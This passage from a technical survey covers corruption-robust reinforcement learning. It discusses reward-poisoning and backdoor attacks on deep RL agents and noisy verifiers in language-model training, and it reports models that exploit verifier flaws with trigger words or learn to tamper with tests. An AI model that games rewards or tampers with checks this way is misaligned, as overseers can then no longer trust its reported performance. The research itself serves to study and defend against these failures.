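where p_min is the smallest positive transition probability under the best robust policy. Their lower bound for KL also contains 1/p_min but not the exponential factor, which is about 10⁸⁷ for ten steps. The title's "near-optimal" therefore fits the chi-squared result much better than the KL one.

The problem is even harder with several agents. *Sample-Efficient Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Online Interaction* (2025) proves that unseen states again rule out sublinear regret. Even without unseen states, the lower bound on regret for long games depends on the number of joint actions, which is 3,125 for five agents with five actions each.

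### False training data and a changed environment

A learner may face both distribution shift and contaminated data. The robot example shows why enlarging the uncertainty set to cover the contamination as well can fail. Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, argue for modelling the two separately. The method should reduce to ordinary outlier-robust learning when there is no shift, and to ordinary distributionally robust optimization when there is no false data. They show that many earlier formulations fail at least one of these checks.

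Their own results are for supervised learning with generalized linear models. They measure shifts by the Wasserstein-1 distance, the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. If 1 percent of the training points lie 1,000 units from where they should be, they alone can move the distribution by 10. A single set enlarged to cover that distance would be far too cautious if the expected shift is only 0.1.

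For the losses studied, preparing for a shift is equivalent to adding a penalty on large weights. The algorithm therefore minimizes a penalized loss and uses a robust mean wherever its weight updates need an average over the contaminated features. If a fraction ε of the samples is false, the error in the worst-case loss is of order √ε. This guarantee requires about d/ε samples, up to logarithmic factors, and features with bounded covariance.

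*On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning* combines corrupted data with an environment that changes in response to the deployed policy, as when users adapt to a recommendation system. The learner therefore has to retrain repeatedly. A fraction ε of its training data may be false, so it estimates each coordinate of the gradient with a robust mean. Robust MDP methods instead optimize the policy for the worst transitions in a set and don't assume that the environment reacts to the policy.

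## Why these guarantees seldom protect deep reinforcement learning

Deep reinforcement learning represents policies and value functions with neural networks. Its standard algorithms, such as deep Q-learning and the policy gradient method PPO, have no guarantee against corruption. The robust algorithms in the earlier sections do, but their guarantees assume that the corruption budget is small, the function class is well behaved, harm is measured only through average reward, and some of the learner's inputs are clean. Real training pipelines often violate several of these assumptions at once.

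### Budgets at the scale of a neural network

Suppose an engineer uses a network's last layer as a feature vector with d = 1,000 and trains for 100,000 episodes of ten steps, where the total reward per episode is at most 1. Regret can then be at most 100,000. The corruption term dC in the bound for CR-LSVI-UCB reaches that maximum at C = 100. An episode with entirely false rewards and transitions can add 20 to C, so five such episodes are enough to reach 100.

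The bound is useless here even without an adversary. Its clean term, √(d³H²T), is 100 million, and it exceeds the largest possible regret until about 100 billion episodes have passed. The example also favors the bound by assuming a linear MDP, which needs fixed features, whereas a network's features change throughout training.

More data doesn't help if a fixed fraction of it is contaminated, since when d is 1,000, one unit of corruption in every thousandth episode already makes dC equal to T. In the offline setting, the lower bound for contaminated datasets also contains the factor d, so a better algorithm can't remove it in general. Tran and colleagues note that with deep models, it is increasingly common for the feature dimension to be far larger than the number of samples. Their bounds avoid this problem only if few of the features matter.

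A vacuous bound doesn't prove that training will fail, so whether it does has to be tested by experiment. In *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Zeng and Singh (2022) let an adversary change the rewards in 0.5 to 20 percent of training steps. The adversary knew neither the learning algorithm nor the environment's dynamics, and its changes within an episode had to total less than the difference between the best and worst possible returns. They tested six algorithms and eight standard control tasks, with ten runs per setting. Each run was scored by the best policy it reached during training, which favours the learner.

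Changing rewards at random times mostly left performance close to that of clean training. Corruption that depended on the agent's action usually lowered performance significantly, although it failed in a few cases, such as one form of deep Q-learning on a lunar-landing task. None of the six algorithms had a robustness guarantee, so these results don't contradict any theorem. In the task where Xu and colleagues checked, the agent rarely took the affected actions after the first few epochs, so the adversary had few rewards left to change, as in the bandit attacks.

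The same paper reports that reversing rewards, the attack used to test Filtered Policy Gradient, is comparatively weak. That algorithm's good results on simulated robots may therefore overstate its robustness.

### Assumptions nobody can check, and weights nobody can compute

The theory for general function classes assumes Bellman completeness. To check this assumption for a network, an engineer would have to apply the true Bellman operator to every function the network can represent, but that operator is unknown, which is why learning is needed in the first place.

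The coverage condition behind the dC/T term in CR-PEVI's bound is even harder to satisfy, because a large network can represent two functions that agree almost everywhere but differ sharply in one small region. The constant c in that condition is then close to zero, which makes the bound very large no matter how varied the dataset is.

CR-PEVI's weights also depend on the largest disagreement between any two plausible functions, which is intractable to compute for a neural network. Ye therefore tests a substitute called UWMSG, which trains ten Q-networks and uses the standard deviation of their predictions as the uncertainty. UWMSG adds uncertainty weights to the regression in MSG, an existing offline method that uses such an ensemble to penalize uncertain actions.

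The experiments used three simulated robots from a standard offline benchmark, four types of corruption and ten random seeds. The average return was 2,212.8 with the weights and 1,083.6 without them, a gain of 104 percent. The average uses raw returns, so the running cheetah, which has the largest scores, accounts for about two thirds of the improvement. The gain was 195 percent for the cheetah, 81 percent for a walking robot and 29 percent for a hopping one. The weights raised the average return in all twelve combinations of task and corruption, which is stronger evidence than the 104 percent gain.

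These tests are much milder than the theory's worst case. Even in the attacks labelled adversarial, the corrupted samples were picked at random, and only the false values were chosen to do harm. An adversary that targeted the rarest state-action pairs, as in the lower bound, might do more damage with the same number of changes. Returns on the cheetah task still fell from about 7,300 under random false rewards to about 1,000 under adversarial ones. The strength of the weighting was also tuned separately for each task, and someone with only a poisoned dataset may have no reliable score to tune it with.

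Other practical methods use different ideas from robust statistics. Robust implicit Q-learning uses a Huber loss, which grows linearly instead of quadratically for large errors, so one extreme target has less influence on the fit. It also takes a chosen quantile of several Q-networks' estimates. Robust decision transformers predict actions from sequences of past data, give less weight to entries the model predicts badly, and gradually replace suspicious entries with the model's own predictions.

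### A backdoor can leave the average reward intact

An adversary may want to plant a backdoor rather than cause high regret. A backdoored policy performs normally until a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in its observations, and then takes an action the adversary chose. A regret of 1,000 over a million episodes is excellent, but it allows a policy to lose everything in one episode per thousand. If the trigger never occurs in the clean environment, the backdoor adds no regret.

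In *SleeperNets*, Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024) construct a poisoned MDP and prove that its best policy always takes the adversary's action in states containing the trigger, while acting optimally for the clean MDP in ordinary states. A better learning algorithm therefore makes the attack more reliable. Even a proof that the learner has found the best policy for the clean MDP wouldn't rule out the backdoor.

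In their experiments, the adversary could alter a small fraction of the observations and the associated rewards. They trained PPO agents on six tasks, including simulated driving, stock trading and video games, with three seeds for each. In the best setting for each task, the agents took the adversary's action essentially every time the trigger appeared, and kept at least 96.5 percent of a clean agent's return. On one task, the adversary poisoned as few as six in a million observations.

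Rathbun and colleagues acknowledge that their reward changes can be very large, which would make them easier to detect. One defence is to clip rewards to their natural range, which works well in the theory of bounded rewards. In *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2024) describe an attack that keeps rewards inside that range and alters other parts of the training data. They report complete success on several tasks, with little loss of ordinary performance.

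*Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026) describes a backdoor attack that works through the simulator, without access to the agent's rewards. The attack matched earlier reward-changing attacks on tasks with discrete actions and did better on tasks with continuous ones. The backdoor also carried over to real robots. In a reward-corruption theorem, C = 0 for this attack. Theorems for corrupted transitions cover some changes made by a simulator, but their guarantees still concern the final policy's value in the clean MDP.

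### Certificates for a few trajectories

A certificate is a guarantee computed for one trained policy. It gives the amount of the dataset an adversary could have changed without altering the policy's action, or without lowering its return below some level. For offline learning, Ye cites work by Wu and colleagues that obtains certificates by aggregating policies.

The engineer splits the trajectories into separate parts by a fixed rule, trains one policy on each part and lets the policies vote on every action. A false trajectory affects only the part that contains it, so it can change at most one vote. If 35 of 50 policies choose one action in some state and 15 choose another, nine false trajectories can't change the winner, because the vote would still be at least 26 to 24. This argument needs no assumption about the network or the Bellman operator. It also holds in states that contain a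 trigger, as long as the vote there has a wide enough margin.

The certified sizes are small, however. Fifty policies can certify robustness to at most 24 false trajectories, even if they all agree and the dataset has 100,000 trajectories. To certify robustness when 1 percent of that dataset is false, the engineer would need more than 2,000 policies, each trained on only about 50 trajectories. Policies trained on so little data would probably perform badly and disagree more, which would shrink the margin.

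Adding noise during training can give a different certificate. Suppose the noise is strong enough that replacing one trajectory changes the probability of any training outcome by a factor of at most 1.05. Replacing ten trajectories then changes it by a factor of at most 1.05¹⁰, or about 1.63. If returns can't be negative, the expected return remains at least 61 percent of its clean value. Replacing 100 trajectories raises the maximum factor to about 131, so the certificate guarantees less than 1 percent of the clean return. Stronger noise would extend the guarantee to more false trajectories but make learning harder.

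### False rewards in language-model training

Developers use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards to train language models to reason and write code. A verifier checks each answer against a reference, or runs the model's program on a set of tests, and usually returns a reward of 1 or 0. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, samples a group of answers to the same prompt. To compute each answer's advantage, it subtracts the group's average reward from the answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage.

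Verifiers make many mistakes even without an adversary. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of these errors. Rule-based checkers for mathematics seldom accept wrong answers, but on average they reject between 7 and 14 percent of correct ones, often because of formatting. On one mathematics benchmark, a language model used as a verifier accepted 33.6 percent of wrong answers and rejected 16.2 percent of correct ones.

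At these rates C grows in proportion to T, so the additive bounds guarantee nothing. Training can still succeed because random mistakes do far less harm than adversarial ones. If the verifier accepts wrong answers with probability f and rejects correct ones with probability g, the average difference in reward between a correct and a wrong answer shrinks from 1 to

J = 1 − f − g.

As long as J is positive, correct answers still earn more on average. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, model training as a bandit whose arms are groups of similar answers. If p is the probability of a wrong answer, then under small GRPO steps p changes at a rate of

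−η·J·p²(1 − p)² / σ(p),

where η is the learning rate and σ(p) is the standard deviation of the noisy reward. The model improves if J is positive, drifts if J is zero and gets worse if J is negative. Training runs of a three-billion-parameter model on Python problems showed the predicted change of direction at J = 0.

The formula also helps explain why two verifiers with the same J can give different results. At J = 0.3, one verifier could have 60 percent false positives and 10 percent false negatives, and another could have the reverse. When 90 percent of the model's answers are wrong, σ is about 0.48 for the first and 0.34 for the second, so learning is 1.4 times as fast with mostly false negatives. When only 10 percent are wrong, learning is faster with mostly false positives. Gupta and Joshi report that in the experiments at J = 0.3, accuracy reached 16.0 percent with mostly false negatives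 and 14.6 percent with mostly false positives, compared with 20.8 percent with clean rewards. Most answers were still wrong at that stage, so the order of the two results agrees with the formula.

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter model on 374 programming problems and tested it on another 90. They sometimes reversed the test results for all the answers in a group. With 20 percent of groups reversed, the average score was within one percentage point of the score without reversals, although the 95 percent confidence interval included a loss of nearly three points. The loss was about two points with 30 percent of groups reversed, and large with 40 percent or more.

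Reversing all the rewards in a group reverses every advantage, so the expected signal keeps its direction but is multiplied by 1 − 2p, where p is now the probability of a reversal. At 20 percent, it keeps 60 percent of its strength. Reversing the rewards of individual answers did more damage in the few runs that tested it, probably in part because of the division by the standard deviation. If all eight answers in a group are correct, reversing every reward leaves the rewards equal and has no effect, but reversing just one gives that correct answer an advantage of about −2.6, which strongly discourages it.

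### Errors that the model learns to exploit

Random errors stay equally common throughout training, but many real errors depend on what the answer contains, so the model can learn to write answers that trigger them. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added both kinds of error to an otherwise perfect verifier for arithmetic problems and trained two models from different families. Random errors mostly delayed learning. So did rejecting correct answers in a particular format, because the models switched to another format. Accepting every answer that contained a certain word was much more harmful.

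With a clean verifier, the model reached 85.6 percent accuracy. The effect of rewarding a particular word depended on the word. Rewarding "Certainly" made the model begin its answers politely, and its accuracy stopped rising at 64.3 percent. Rewarding "python" taught it to write code-like text followed by an arbitrary number, and its accuracy fell to 0.6 percent.

Egashira and colleagues explain the difference by averaging the true advantage of all answers that contain the trigger. If that average is negative and the trigger is common before training, rewarding the trigger reinforces bad answers and performance collapses. If the average is positive, accuracy tends to level off below the clean result. The initial error rate predicts the outcome poorly. In another test, the verifier accepted answers within a certain distance of the correct number. Accepting only answers on one side of the correct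 number halved the range of accepted errors but led to worse results, probably because the model learned to overestimate or underestimate.

The table compares final percentage scores under false and clean rewards. For the model acting as verifier, both figures are the best scores during training.

| Error in the reward | Reported by | False rewards | Clean rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole groups reversed, 30 percent | Plesner and colleagues | 87.0 | 89.0 |
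| Questions reversed, 40 percent | Gupta and Joshi | 72.0 | 75.9 |
| Small model as verifier | Plesner and colleagues | 70.4 | 90.0 |
| "Certainly" always accepted | Gupta and Joshi | 64.3 | 85.6 |
| "python" always accepted | Gupta and Joshi | 0.6 | 85.6 |

The corruption budget describes the last two rows poorly, because learning leads the model towards the answers that the verifier misjudges. An error that affects few answers at first can affect nearly all later, so C ends up close to T. The theory of errors proportional to an action's gap doesn't help either, because it requires the error to be at most half the gap. When the verifier accepts a wrong answer, the error is as large as the whole gap, so wrong and correct answers get the same reward.

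Such collapses also happen with verifiers that nobody designed to fail. Gupta and Joshi describe a run with a language-model judge that was easily fooled by phrases that sound like the start of an argument. In the end, 94 percent of the trained model's outputs consisted of "Thought Process:". With another judge, five of ten runs on a mathematics dataset collapsed, mostly to empty answers.

Bad examples can enter the training data before reinforcement learning begins. In a study from the same survey, six models first learned from another model's solutions, 1.2 percent of which cheated by tampering with the tests. Two of the six began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed. Models could tamper with the verifier in every run, but without these examples only two of eight learned to cheat, and their performance stalled instead of collapsing. If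 C includes only false rewards, the bounds do not account for the demonstrations.

Human preferences raise a similar difficulty. The survey cites work in which a leading noise-robust method did significantly worse in some settings when mistakes in the preferences depended on features of the options. A method with no explicit noise removal often did better.

### How far the evidence on language models goes

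Some apparent robustness to false rewards may come from what a model learned in earlier training. Random rewards raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a mathematics benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Other model families improved little or got worse. The bandit model predicts no systematic gain from random rewards, because J is zero for them. Gupta and Joshi report three competing explanations: a side effect of clipping in the training algorithm, benchmark questions in the model's earlier training data, and the general strength of the model. Direct evidence supports the second, since the model could complete 54.6 percent of the benchmark's problems from the first 60 percent of their text.

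The range of models studied is also narrow. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and few trained models had more than 32 billion parameters. Models of similar size differ in how much noise they tolerate. One Qwen model lost only about four points with 40 percent of questions reversed, while Llama 3.1 8B collapsed at 30 percent.

Most defences have been tested against only one type of error. If the error rates f and g are known, the algorithm can correct its updates for them. Under artificial format errors, one such correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2, but with real verifiers it gained only 1.2 to 2.8 points. Even with the true error rates, it failed when the false reference answers came from the model's own typical mistakes. Only seven studies tested defences against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning. In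 one, retraining the judges on inputs known to fool them prevented all eight collapses, but a new search found other inputs that fooled the retrained judges 9 to 31 percent of the time.

### Ideas that carried over

A defender of the theory can answer that its bounds were never meant to certify a particular robot or chatbot, and that its ideas have been more useful than its constants. The clearest example is uncertainty weighting, which was devised for linear bandits but still helped when Ye used a rough version with neural networks. Another is Filtered Policy Gradient, which uses a filter from robust statistics.

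The bandit model of language-model training went further by making a testable prediction about neural networks. Rad and colleagues predicted the point at which training turns from learning to unlearning, and found it there in experiments. The prediction fails once the language model can exploit the verifier's errors, but when the errors are random, a simple bandit model with a few arms can describe a large network.

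Verifying a few rewards has also helped in deep reinforcement learning, though how well it works depends on which rewards are verified. In the arithmetic experiments, Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty verifier with a perfect one in some training steps. Doing this in one step in ten turned most plateaus into delays, but preventing a collapse took one step in two. The models usually kept producing the trigger but learned to combine it with correct answers. Gupta and Joshi studied training that uses the model's own majority answer as the reference. They report that correct labels for 20 percent of the problems prevented collapse when the problems were selected, but not when they were random. Robust exploration follows a similar principle, since it collects observations where false data would otherwise have the most influence.
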